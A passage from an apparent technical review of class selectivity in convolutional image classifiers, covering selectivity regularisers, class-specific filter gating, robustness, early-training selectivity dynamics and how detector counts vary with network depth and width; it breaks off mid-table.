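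### Selectivity or regularisation in general

The 2-point gain in ResNet18 is unlikely to be a fluke, because Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks per setting. But it came from one architecture on one dataset, at a baseline accuracy of only about 52%. After they set aside a validation set, Tiny ImageNet had 450 training images per class. A network with so few examples can easily overfit, and many kinds of constraint on its weights or activations reduce overfitting. The penalty could have helped simply by acting as one of these constraints, and not because class selectivity is bad.

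The way training estimates the SI makes this more plausible. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the reported SIs on the whole test set, but the regulariser used one batch of training images at a time. ResNet18's batches had 4,096 images, or about 20 per class, and the CIFAR-10 batches had 256, or about 26 per class. Under the assumptions that gave 0.17 for the Tiny ImageNet test set, chance alone would give a unit an SI of roughly 0.25 on the Tiny ImageNet batches and 0.15 on the CIFAR-10 batches. The penalty would therefore constrain activations in general, because it would make even units with no class preference less variable relative to their mean activation.

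A useful control would shuffle the labels within each batch before calculating the SI, but still use the true labels for the cross-entropy. This would keep the general constraint but remove its link to class. If ResNet18 still gained 2 points, lower class selectivity could not be the reason. Leavitt and Morcos don't report such a control.

This objection applies less to the finding that accuracy holds up after a large fall in SI. A general benefit could still have hidden some harm from losing selectivity, but it would have had to offset that harm over a wide range of penalties and in different architectures.

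Batches also make the method hard to extend to larger datasets. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a random batch of 256 images would include only about 226 classes, most with a single image, so the SI would largely measure selectivity for individual images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, describe datasets with many classes as an open problem for the regulariser.

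The penalty also acts only on the kind of selectivity that SI measures. It hardly affects a filter for vertical edges, whose SI is already low, and the same is partly true of a lamp detector in a scene classifier. Leavitt and Morcos limit their conclusions to convolutional image classifiers.

### Assigning filters to classes

Some researchers make filters class-specific on purpose, usually because such filters are easier to interpret. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, did this in the last convolutional layer only. They added a matrix $G$ of learnable gates, with one value between 0 and 1 for each pairing of a class and a filter. During part of training, the network multiplies each filter's activations by its gate for the image's true class, so the image can only use filters assigned to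 that class. The full objective is

$$\text{CE}(y, \tilde{y}) + \lambda_1\, \text{CE}(y, \tilde{y}^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1, g)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $\tilde{y}$ is the ordinary prediction and $\tilde{y}^{G}$ is the prediction with the gates in place. The last term penalises the sum of all the gates once it exceeds a limit $g$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the terms. Each filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class. In practice, Liang and colleagues alternated between ordinary and gated epochs. At test time the true class is unknown, so the network runs without the gates.

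| Network and dataset | Classes | Filters in last convolutional layer | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, gated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| ResNet152, animals from PASCAL VOC | 6 | 2,048 | 84.47% | 85.18% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 69.76% | 67.84% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where the difference in accuracy is 23 of 10,000 test images. The gain on PASCAL VOC is about 12 of 1,700 images, and the two versions of that network also differed in which layers stayed frozen during training. On ImageNet, however, the gated network lost 1.9 percentage points, or about 960 of 50,000 images, which is too many to explain by the choice of test images. They report a single accuracy for each network, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

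The number of filters per class may explain the difference. In the CIFAR-10 network, the gates settled at one class per filter, which leaves about six filters for each class. The ImageNet network had only 512 filters for 1,000 classes, and its gates added up to about 0.8 per class. Many classes had to share filters, which the penalty discouraged, or had only weak gates.

Differences in training may explain why these results seem to conflict with the immediate drop in accuracy that Leavitt and Morcos found when they rewarded selectivity in the last three layers of ResNet20. The gates affected only one layer, and on CIFAR-10 two out of every three epochs were ordinary training. The gated predictions also had to be right for every class, which encourages the network to give each class some filters, while the SI reward has no such requirement. Class-specific filters in the last convolutional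 layer can therefore reduce accuracy very little when there are enough of them, even though rewarding a high SI does reduce it.

The gates made the network more dependent on particular filters. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters assigned to planes, the gated CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised them after losing the 10% of filters that were most active for planes.

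*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) groups this method with others that constrain filters during training. One of them, ICNN, encourages each filter to respond to one small region of the image. Such a filter may detect an ear or a wheel, which several classes can share, so these methods don't necessarily raise the SI.

### Corrupted images and deliberate attacks

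The results so far are for clean test images. Leavitt and Morcos used the same regulariser to test accuracy on altered images and found that the best level of selectivity depends on the type of alteration.

They first tested the networks on versions of the test sets with common kinds of damage, such as noise or changes in brightness and contrast, at five levels of severity. Less selective networks were more accurate on these images. ResNet18's average accuracy on damaged Tiny ImageNet images rose from 13.5% to 17% at $\alpha = -2$, with improvements for all 15 types of damage. ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15 types, and ResNet20 improved on 14 of the 19 types for CIFAR-10.

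Less selective ResNet18 networks were also more accurate on clean images, but that explains only part of their gain on damaged images. Accuracy on damaged images was about 26% of clean accuracy under ordinary training and at least 31% at $\alpha = -2$. Leavitt and Morcos also corrected for clean accuracy and found that lower selectivity still helped in all three networks.

Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. These attacks use the network's gradients to find a small change to the image that raises the loss as much as possible. Leavitt and Morcos used a single-step attack and one that takes many small steps. Under weak attacks, the networks' accuracy differed mainly because their clean accuracy differed. As the attacks grew stronger, the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy, although this did not hold for ResNet20 at the two highest selectivity settings, where clean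 accuracy was already poor.

A network can appear to resist such attacks only because its gradients give the attacker little useful information. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos created adversarial images using ordinary networks and tested the regularised networks on them. The more selective networks still resisted strong attacks better, so uninformative gradients can't fully explain their robustness.

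Leavitt and Morcos attribute the trade-off to how units respond to image changes. In less selective networks, a small change to the input produced a larger change in the output, and sensitivity varied less across units and images. An attacker can push many reliably sensitive units in a harmful direction at once. Ordinary damage isn't aimed at those units, so spreading class information across them may dilute the damage's effect. The measurements fit this account, but they did not vary sensitivity separately from selectivity.

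They also tested whether training for robustness changes selectivity. AugMix, a training method that mixes randomly altered copies of each image, lowered the mean SI by about as much as a penalty of −0.1 or −0.2. Training on adversarial images raised it, once they excluded dead units. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity and robustness each affect the other. The regulariser experiments are fairly good evidence that selectivity affects robustness. The reverse is less certain, because both training methods change the images a network learns from, which could affect selectivity independently of robustness.

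Changing selectivity made no clear difference to accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers consistently misclassify. Leavitt and Morcos tested ResNet18 and ResNet50 on 2,957 of these images, from the 74 classes that overlap with Tiny ImageNet, and accuracy was similar at every value of $\alpha$.

### Familiar objects from unfamiliar angles

Accuracy can also mean recognising a known object from an angle missing from its training images. Madan and colleagues found that networks did this better when their units had a high combined score for selectivity and invariance. The separate scores suggest that invariance matters more. In their experiments with car models, both scores followed the same trends as accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of object and angle, but invariance differed much more between networks.

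Madan and colleagues' selectivity score also differs from the usual SI because they first rescale each unit's average activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A unit that averages 1.2 for one car model and 1.0 for all the others, whatever the angle, has an SI of 0.09 but would score 1 on their measure. A network could therefore have a very low SI and still count as highly selective on their measure, so their results don't contradict the finding that networks can do without a high SI.

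Madan and colleagues ruled out the possibility that separate networks for category and angle did better simply because they had more units in total. A pair of separate networks, each a quarter of the usual width, beat a shared network four times the usual width, even though the pair had only an eighth as many units. But the researchers did not change selectivity or invariance directly, and they describe their evidence on both as correlational.

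## How does selectivity change as accuracy rises during training?

Most ablation experiments use fully trained networks, and Leavitt and Morcos mostly kept their regulariser at a constant strength. Neither approach shows when selectivity appears, or whether it matters more at some stages of training than at others. Ranadive and colleagues therefore trained ten ResNet-50s (50-layer residual networks) on ImageNet for 90 epochs. After every epoch, they calculated each unit's SI on the 50,000 validation images, starting with the random weights at epoch 0. They thought selectivity would most likely follow accuracy, rising quickly and then levelling off, but it didn't follow this pattern in most of the network.

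### An early peak

Most of a ResNet-50's layers belong to four successive modules, which Ranadive and colleagues number 4 to 7. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. It then fell quickly for a few epochs and gradually leveled off in modules 4, 5 and 6, but stayed high in module 7, the one nearest the output.

To time the rise more precisely, they saved a network after every 1,000 batches of 128 images. Selectivity had already risen in every module after 2,000 batches, about a fifth of one pass through the training images. It began to settle after the first few thousand batches.

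Ranadive and colleagues also tracked selectivity in two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Selectivity did not rise early in training in modules 4 and 5 of these networks, but each module settled at about the same level as in ResNet-50.

| Module | Filters per layer, ResNet-50 | Filters per layer, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | Early SI, ResNet-50 | Early SI, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | Settled SI, all three networks |
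|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 64 | Rises, then falls | No early rise | 0.2–0.3 |
| 5 | 512 | 128 | Rises, then falls | No early rise | 0.2–0.3 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 256 | Rises, then falls | Rises | About 0.4 |
| 7 | 2,048 | 512 | Rises and stays high | Rises | About 0.7 |

The levels at which selectivity settles in modules 4 and 5 may reflect little real preference for particular classes. With 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, a unit whose activations were unrelated to class would have an SI of about 0.2 if their standard deviation equalled their mean. Chance would probably produce a lower SI in these modules, because averaging over a large feature map makes activations less variable. Chance could also contribute to the early peak if activations varied more, relative to their mean, at that stage. A second measure, such as mutual information, would help rule this out.

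Within a single training run, the correlation between selectivity and accuracy depends on which module is measured and which checkpoints are included. Suppose a module's mean SI were 0.10 before training and then 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.32 and 0.30 at five later checkpoints, with accuracy higher each time. The rank correlation between SI and accuracy would be +1 for the first two checkpoints, −1 for the last five and −0.14 for all six. A module like module 7, where selectivity rises and stays high, would never show such a strong negative correlation.

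Most of the change in average selectivity happens by about epoch 5, but accuracy keeps rising long after that. The later gains in accuracy therefore don't depend on further large changes in a module's average SI. However, the average can stay the same while individual units change, for example if one unit becomes a beagle detector as another stops being one.

### Removing selective units at different epochs

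Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the network depended more on its selective units while selectivity was high. At several points in training, they set more and more of a module's units to zero, either starting with the most selective or in random order. They rescaled each epoch's accuracy to run from 0 to 100 so that they could compare the weak early network with the stronger later one, and summarised each accuracy curve by the area under it, as Morcos and colleagues had done.

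In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective units first did more damage in the early epochs than later. The effect was strongest in module 6 and less clear in module 5. Random removal did about the same damage at every epoch, which shows that the network wasn't simply more fragile early in training.

In all three modules, however, random removal did more damage than removing the most selective units first, even in the early epochs. Selective units in these modules were therefore more important early in training than later, but never more important than typical units. In module 7, removing the most selective units first did more damage than random removal throughout training, which is less surprising because the output layer reads class information directly from this module.

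The change over time has another possible explanation. If most units in a module were about equally selective during the peak, ranking them by SI would be nearly random, so removing the top-ranked units would do about as much damage as removing random ones. Later, as most units became less selective, the ranking would more clearly separate the remaining selective units from the rest. Removing the top-ranked units could then do less damage even if no unit changed in importance. Comparing the spread of SIs at different epochs would show how much this matters.

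### The shortcut hypothesis

Class-selective units in early layers are puzzling because many layers separate them from the output. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that these later layers do little at first. Residual connections carry each block's input forward, so later layers can still easily use that input if the block's own contribution is small or close to linear. A crude dog detector in module 4 could then affect the class scores almost directly. Training would favour such detectors in every layer because they reduce the loss quickly. The early detectors would become less useful once the later modules had learned more complex features, and the selectivity left in a trained network would be a remnant of early training.

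To test this idea, they measured how similar the modules were with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA calculates the similarity between a layer's activations for every pair of images, does the same for a second layer, and measures how closely the two sets of similarities match. It is 1 if one layer's activations are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if the two sets of similarities are unrelated. In six networks, module 4 was very similar to the later modules and the output layer during the first few epochs. The similarity then dropped, and after that module 4 resembled module 5 most and module 7 least.

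These results fit the hypothesis, but CKA doesn't measure linearity. It depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and in a network with little training these could reflect something as simple as an image's brightness. Two layers could then look very similar without sharing any class information. A more direct test would be to replace the later modules with a single linear function early in training and measure how much accuracy remained. Training a network without residual connections would also help because, under the hypothesis, they carry the early detectors forward.

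This account also doesn't easily explain why modules 4 and 5 showed no early rise in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. These smaller networks have residual connections too, and they have fewer layers between module 4 and the output, so a shortcut should be at least as easy to learn. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that having fewer layers and far fewer filters may explain the difference, but they don't vary the two separately. They present the whole account as speculation and say that the mechanism is not yet understood.

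### Is the early peak critical?

To test whether the peak matters for learning, Ranadive and colleagues applied the regulariser, which rewards or penalises the mean SI, at different times during training. When they penalised selectivity, they excluded module 7 because they expected selectivity to be important there.

| Strength ($\alpha$) | When active | Modules | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
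| −1 | From epoch 0 | 4–6 | Little difference |
| −5 | From epoch 0 | 4–6 | Lower than when starting at epoch 5 |
| −20 | From epoch 0 | 4–6 | Much lower, with no recovery over 60 epochs |
| −20 | From any of epochs 1 to 5 | 4–6 | Close to ordinary training |
| −20 | First four epochs only | 4–6 | Lower at first, but recovers by about epoch 20 |
| +10 or +20 | First four epochs only | 4–6 | Much lower |
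| +1 or +5 | First four epochs, or one early epoch | 4–7 | Lower |

A network penalised from epoch 0 and one penalised from epoch 1 spend almost all of training under the same strong penalty, but only the first learns poorly. Its training accuracy falls along with its validation accuracy, so the problem isn't just worse generalisation. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also did worse with a penalty from epoch 0 than with one from epoch 5. Modules 4 and 5 of those networks have no early peak, so losing a peak there can't explain the harm.

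Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is necessary during a critical period early in training. "Critical period" normally means a window in which a disturbance causes lasting damage. Ranadive and colleagues cite earlier work by Achille and colleagues in which corrupting the data early in training permanently lowered a network's performance. But Ranadive's network penalised only during the first four epochs doesn't fit the conclusion well, because it recovered once the penalty ended, even though the penalty had kept selectivity from peaking at the usual time.

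The claim could still hold if the peak was only delayed. After the penalty ended at epoch 4, selectivity might have risen and fallen as it normally does in the first few epochs, and this could have allowed the network to recover. The network's SI after epoch 4 would show whether selectivity peaked. If accuracy recovered without a peak, the peak would be unnecessary. If there was a peak, its exact timing would matter less than whether selectivity rose before the network settled into its final solution.

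The experiments support the narrower claim that accurate networks with low selectivity exist, but training does not easily reach them when selectivity is penalized from the start. Networks penalized for high SI in modules 4 to 6 do much better if they first have even one epoch of ordinary training.

Selectivity itself may not be the reason, since any equally strong penalty on an untrained network might slow learning. The settled levels in the table of modules give a mean SI of roughly 0.3 across modules 4 to 6, so a penalty with $\alpha = -20$ would add about 6 to the loss. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of about 6.9, so an untrained network under this penalty can reduce its loss almost as much by flattening its activations as by learning to classify. Applying an equally strong penalty to an SI calculated from shuffled labels would test whether the slowdown is specific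 to selectivity.

*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) points to other changes in this phase, including a critical period and the emergence of small trainable subnetworks in the earliest iterations or epochs. If many disturbances are especially harmful early in training, the harm from penalizing selectivity then is only weak evidence that selectivity has a special role.

The small training batches add to this doubt. Ranadive and colleagues used only 256 images per batch, so few ImageNet classes would appear more than once in a batch. If they calculated the penalty one batch at a time, as Leavitt and Morcos did, it would mostly have penalized strong responses to individual images. The penalty did reduce class selectivity, since the SI also fell on the validation images. But the damage could have come from losing units that respond strongly to a few images, whatever their class.

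The networks' predictions suggest that the disturbance was broad. Ranadive and colleagues counted how often each network predicted each class on the validation set and averaged the counts for the five most common predictions. When they penalised selectivity from epoch 0, this average was higher than usual in the early epochs, which means the network predicted a few classes too often. Rewarding selectivity had the same effect. They suggest that a network without selective units has difficulty learning at first and overfits to a few classes. However, any network that has difficulty learning could show the same imbalance, and this analysis used only two networks.

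They also infer that a network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself, because both raising and lowering selectivity did harm. That goes a little too far, since a weak penalty from the start made little difference, which suggests that selectivity can change at least somewhat without much effect. The reward also still doesn't encourage units to prefer different classes, and at the highest strengths it pushed the SI close to 1.

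Most of these runs were also short. The comparisons of different starting epochs stopped at epoch 20 and the longer runs at epoch 60, while the ordinary networks trained for 90 epochs. The evidence that a later penalty has little effect on *final* accuracy is therefore incomplete.

### Selectivity before training

An untrained network classifies at chance level, so any selectivity it has can't have come from learning the task. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained version, using 256 units from an early layer. For each unit, a program received the nine images that most activated the unit and had to choose which of two other images also activated it strongly. It compared the images by average colour, perceptual similarity as measured by another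 network, or class label.

Low-level properties such as colour were a good guide to what activated a unit in the untrained network, but class labels became a better guide after training. A single score for "interpretability" could miss this change in what the units responded to, because a random filter that happens to weight red heavily will also have similar-looking images among those that activate it most, without having learned anything about classes.

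Klindt and colleagues also grouped similar patterns of activation across many units. The groups were easier to interpret than single units, but this was already true before training. The difference therefore isn't evidence that the network learned to spread its features across units.

Whether untrained networks have units selective for whole categories is more controversial. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested 100 AlexNets with random weights on grey images of faces, scrambled faces and four types of object. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. At the paper's threshold ($P < 0.001$), chance alone would produce at most about 43. The units also preferred faces in image sets not used to find them.

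However, the result provides little evidence about selective filters in the sense used here. Baek and colleagues counted each position in a feature map as a separate unit, which gave 43,264 units from 256 filters, and about 0.6% of those units were face-selective. They also report that the same filter can have different preferences at different positions. The SI averages over all 169 positions, so a preference for faces at one of them would hardly affect it.

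Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used a stricter test and reached the opposite conclusion. To count as face-selective, a unit had to respond more to faces than to every other category, with a $t$-statistic above 7, and show the same preference on a separate set of images. They applied the same test to bodies and scenes. All 36 trained networks had selective units, but none of 20 untrained networks met the criterion across the three categories. Lowering the threshold to 3 produced some candidates in untrained networks, but their preferences didn't consistently carry over to new images.

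Other comparisons mostly agree. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports that candidate face and scene units in an untrained ResNet-50 didn't keep their preferences on new images. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports some category-selective units in an untrained AlexNet, but substantially fewer than in trained networks. Random weights can evidently produce weak preferences, perhaps because images of a category share simple features such as outline or contrast. Strong preferences that carry over to new images seem to need training.

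Faces, bodies and scenes are also much broader categories than most ImageNet classes. Ranadive and colleagues found that the SI on ImageNet itself rose sharply from epoch 0 in every module of ResNet-50, which is the best evidence that random weights don't account for its peak.

### Object detectors, concepts and edges

Class-selective units and object detectors can develop at different times. Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to saved copies of their scene-trained AlexNet. Object and part detectors began to appear in the last convolutional layer after about 10,000 iterations of 256 images each, or slightly more than one pass through the training images. That is about 3% of the standard training run of 300,000 iterations. Units didn't change from texture or material detectors into object or part detectors during training.

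By comparison, the SI in ResNet-50 had risen after a tenth as many images. After two passes through ImageNet, about as many images as the AlexNet had seen when detectors began to appear, the SI in modules 4 to 6 was already falling. The comparison is rough because the networks, tasks and measures all differ. Bau and colleagues don't relate the number of detectors at each checkpoint to accuracy, so their results show when detectors emerge but not whether accuracy depends on them.

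Concepts can also become easier to find in combinations of units. *FastCAV* (2025) describes a fast way to calculate concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that separate images with a concept from images without it. As a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, these directions separated the images more and more accurately, with large jumps after each tenfold cut in the learning rate. A network's classification accuracy usually jumps at the same points.

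This is compatible with the fall in SI in the early and middle modules, because a concept can become easier to detect from many units together while each unit becomes less selective for a class. The cuts in the learning rate may improve both the concept directions and classification, without one causing the other.

Selectivity for edges follows yet another course. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, studied public checkpoints of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a model trained to match images with text. It is a vision transformer, a design that divides an image into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. They showed it striped patterns at 36 orientations and calculated an orientation selectivity index for each unit:

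$$OSI = \frac{\left|\sum_k r(\theta_k)\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r(\theta_k)}$$

Here $r(\theta_k)$ is the unit's response to stripes at angle $\theta_k$, minus its lowest response. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally at every angle and 1 for a unit that responds at only one. The factor of 2 is there because stripes look the same after half a turn. Mohan and colleagues also shuffled the angles to estimate how high the index could be by chance, and compared each checkpoint with an untrained network.

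Shallow layers, which were the most orientation-selective, reached their final level of selectivity very early in training. Early and middle layers ended up with more orientation-selective units than the untrained network had, while deep layers gradually lost orientation selectivity. In ResNet-50, class selectivity in the early and middle modules fell from its peak, but it stayed high in the last module. The two models differ in design and training task, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The results do fit the idea that early layers keep features useful for many classes, while late layers specialise in the classes themselves. If so, the SI of early layers could fall as their features improve without causing the improvement.

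## Do deeper, wider and more accurate networks have more selective filters?

Class selectivity is usually highest near a trained network's output. This doesn't imply that networks with more layers have more selective filters, because a layer's position and the network's total number of layers are separate variables. The evidence on position is much better than the evidence on the number of layers.

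### From input to output

Morcos and colleagues found that the SI rose with layer depth in both their 11-layer CIFAR-10 network and their 50-layer ImageNet network. They compare this with earlier work in which linear probes predicted the class more accurately from later layers. Each probe used a whole layer, so class information seems to become easier to extract with depth, both from single units and from combinations of them.

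Concepts follow a similar progression across layers. In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers and more objects and parts in the last. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the same study, also sorts people's descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained on scenes by type. The table omits materials, parts and whole scenes, which were less common.

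| Layer | Units | Units with an accepted description | Colour or texture | Object | Object units as a share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 2% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 9% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 28% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 33% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 45% |

Conv4 has more object units than conv5, but conv5 is smaller, so object units make up a larger share of it. The choice between counts and shares matters even more when comparing layers from different networks.

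The SI may exaggerate the trend because feature maps shrink towards the output, from about 32 by 32 positions to about 4 by 4 in the 11-layer network. The unit in the earlier example, which has a background level of 0.2 and rises to 10 at a single position for its preferred class, had an SI of 0.40 on a 6-by-6 map. The same response would give an SI of 0.02 on a 32-by-32 map and 0.60 on a 4-by-4 map. But shrinking maps can't explain the shift from textures to objects, because people described the units from the image patches that activated them most, not from averaged maps.

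The rise in selectivity is also uneven. Ranadive and colleagues measured the SI after every block of their residual networks, where a block is a few layers with one residual connection around them. In ResNet-50, selectivity rose from block to block within modules 6 and 7, stayed roughly level within module 5, and fell within module 4. It fell within modules 4 and 5 in ResNet-34, and within modules 4, 5 and 6 in ResNet-18. If a researcher compared two networks using one early layer from each, the result could depend on which blocks the layers came from.

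### Architectures ranked by concept detectors

The best-known comparison between architectures uses concept detectors instead of the SI. Bau and colleagues counted the unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of four networks and found the most in ResNet-152, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues added DenseNet-161, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, it ranked second.

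Both papers suggest that deeper architectures allow more interpretable units. AlexNet fits this pattern, with the fewest layers and the fewest detectors. But GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, had fewer detectors than VGG-16, with 16, and DenseNet-161 had fewer than ResNet-152 despite having more layers. Accuracy doesn't explain the ranking much better. ResNet-152 is the most accurate of the original four on ImageNet and AlexNet is the least accurate, but the two networks differ in so many ways that almost any property of modern networks would correlate with accuracy.

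One such property is the number of units. Morcos and colleagues argue that if a fixed fraction of units were concept-selective, a network with more units would have more detectors without being more selective. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152. Morcos and colleagues add that depth could also raise the number of detectors, because selectivity increases towards the output. They caution that their results are hard to compare with these because both the data and the measure of selectivity differ.

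Zhou, Bau and colleagues accept the objection that their count of unique detectors might favour large networks. They also divided the count by the number of units, which put VGG-16 first. They still preferred the raw count because it better reflects how many different concepts a layer covers. That is reasonable for that purpose, but the count doesn't measure how selective a typical filter is.

The share of units that are detectors, duplicates included, would be a better measure of selectivity than the number of unique detectors, which favours large layers, or that number divided by the number of units, which favours small ones. Suppose half of the units in every layer are detectors, and each detects one of the same 100 concepts, chosen at random. A layer with 256 units would have about 72 unique detectors (28% of its units), one with 512 would have about 92 (18%), and one with 2,048 would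 have all 100 (5%). The largest layer has the highest count and the lowest ratio, although a unit is equally likely to be a detector in all three.

None of these figures reflects how good the detectors are. A unit that barely passes the IoU threshold of 0.04 counts as much as the bus and aeroplane detectors in ResNet and DenseNet, some of which have an IoU above 0.25.

The last convolutional layer is also closer to the output in ResNet-152 than in AlexNet or VGG-16. AlexNet and VGG-16 have two fully connected layers between it and the output layer, while ResNet-152 only averages each feature map before the output layer. Since selectivity tends to rise towards the output, this difference alone could make the filters in ResNet-152's last convolutional layer more selective.

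### Widening a single network

Changing the width of one architecture avoids many of these problems. Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on 365 kinds of scene. The wider network had many more detectors, and they covered many more distinct concepts, but its accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points lower than the standard network's.

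In another version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues also tripled the width of every earlier convolutional layer except the first. The number of detectors rose in all the convolutional layers, and accuracy was about 0.5 points higher than in the standard network. In both cases, the number of detectors rose a lot while accuracy barely changed. If a shortage of detectors had been limiting AlexNet's accuracy, the extra detectors should have raised it more.

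Both wide networks also lacked AlexNet's two hidden fully connected layers and instead passed the average of each map straight to the output layer, as ResNet does. This put the last convolutional layer next to the output, which could have produced more detectors even without the extra width. A 256-unit network with the same final layers would have separated the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

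Widening the layer from 768 units to 1,024 or 2,048 added few unique concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached a limit on how many concepts it can separate, or that only a limited number of concepts help with recognising scenes. The plateau could also come from the way they counted concepts. In the example with 100 concepts, quadrupling the layer from 512 to 2,048 units adds only eight unique detectors, while the total number of detectors quadruples. Knowing the total number of detectors in the widest layers would help to tell these explanations apart.

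### Similar accuracy, different units

The same two papers describe other changes to AlexNet that, together with the wide versions, show how much the number of detectors can vary while accuracy stays nearly the same.

| Change to AlexNet | Task | Accuracy | Concept detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting weights (three networks) | 205 scenes | About 50.0% each | About the same number |
| No dropout | 205 scenes | 49.2% | Fewer for objects, more for textures |
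| Batch normalisation | 205 scenes | 50.5% | Far fewer |
| Last convolutional layer tripled, hidden fully connected layers removed | 365 scenes | About 0.5 points lower | Many more |
| The same, with conv2 to conv4 also tripled | 365 scenes | About 0.5 points higher | Many more |
| Last convolutional layer's output rotated at random, later layers retrained | 365 scenes | 51.7%, or 51.9% without the rotation | Far fewer |

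Among the altered networks, accuracy and the number of detectors had no consistent relationship. The network with batch normalisation was slightly more accurate and had far fewer detectors, while the network without dropout was slightly less accurate and had fewer object detectors. Each altered version seems to have been a single network, so differences of half a point don't mean much. The three networks with new starting weights had nearly identical accuracies, which suggests that accuracy varies little between runs, but three runs are too few to measure this variation well.

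In the earlier rotation experiment, the later part of the network reversed the rotation exactly, which a trained network might never learn to do. Zhou, Bau and colleagues therefore froze AlexNet up to its last pooling step and retrained the later layers from scratch, with or without a random rotation in between. Both versions improved on the original accuracy of 50.3% by about the same amount, so ordinary training can make good use of a layer with few concept detectors.

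Bau and colleagues think batch normalisation reduces the number of detectors because it "whitens" the activations, which makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. They don't test this intuition. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, whereas full whitening would also remove the correlations between units, so the comparison with a random rotation is loose.

Batch normalisation complicates comparisons between architectures because ResNet and DenseNet use it, but the original AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet don't. It sharply reduced the number of unique detectors in AlexNet, yet ResNet-152 had the highest number. ResNet-152's greater width or depth may have more than offset the reduction, or batch normalisation may affect residual networks differently.

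### Accuracy on new tasks

Bau and colleagues related the number of detectors to accuracy, but only on tasks the networks had not been trained for. They passed photographs of 40 human activities, from a dataset called action40, through each network and trained a linear classifier on the activations of the last convolutional layer, leaving the network unchanged. The classifiers tended to be more accurate when the network had more unique object detectors.

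Zhou, Bau and colleagues found the same positive correlation on three other collections: indoor scenes, a broader set of scenes, and 256 kinds of object. They suggest that training tasks that encourage more concept detectors may also produce features that transfer better.

The plots show two clusters, one for networks trained on human labels and one for self-supervised networks. A self-supervised network learns from a task that needs no human labels, such as restoring the colour in grey photographs or reordering the shuffled pieces of a picture. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Nearly all of them were also versions of AlexNet, while the networks trained on labels included VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

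Much of the correlation could therefore come from the difference between the clusters. Training on a large labelled dataset may produce both object detectors and features that transfer well, without the detectors causing the better transfer. A correlation within each cluster would be more informative, but neither paper reports one.

A ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet gave the best result on action40, even though it had fewer unique object detectors than a ResNet-152 trained on the 365 scene classes. The two networks had the same architecture, depth and width, so these can't explain the difference. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on both how many concepts a network has and whether they suit the new task. This is plausible, and networks trained on scenes transferred better to other scene datasets, while networks trained on ImageNet transferred better to objects. It also means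 that the number of detectors is an unreliable guide to accuracy, even when the architecture is fixed.

### A difference made by averaging

Ranadive and colleagues compared the SI across network sizes more directly, and found that each module's SI settled at about the same level in ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is normally about six percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-18, so a large gain in accuracy doesn't seem to require a higher SI. However, these networks differ in depth, width and block design, and the effects of these differences on the SI could have cancelled out.

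The simplest summary of a network's selectivity is the average SI over every output channel of every block, but this average could hide the agreement between the ResNets. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 could have different averages even if their four modules had identical SIs of 0.25, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70, which are close to the levels that Ranadive and colleagues found.

| Module | SI in both networks | ResNet-18: blocks × channels | ResNet-50: blocks × channels |
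|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 × 64 = 128 | 3 × 256 = 768 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2 × 128 = 256 | 4 × 512 = 2,048 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2 × 256 = 512 | 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 |
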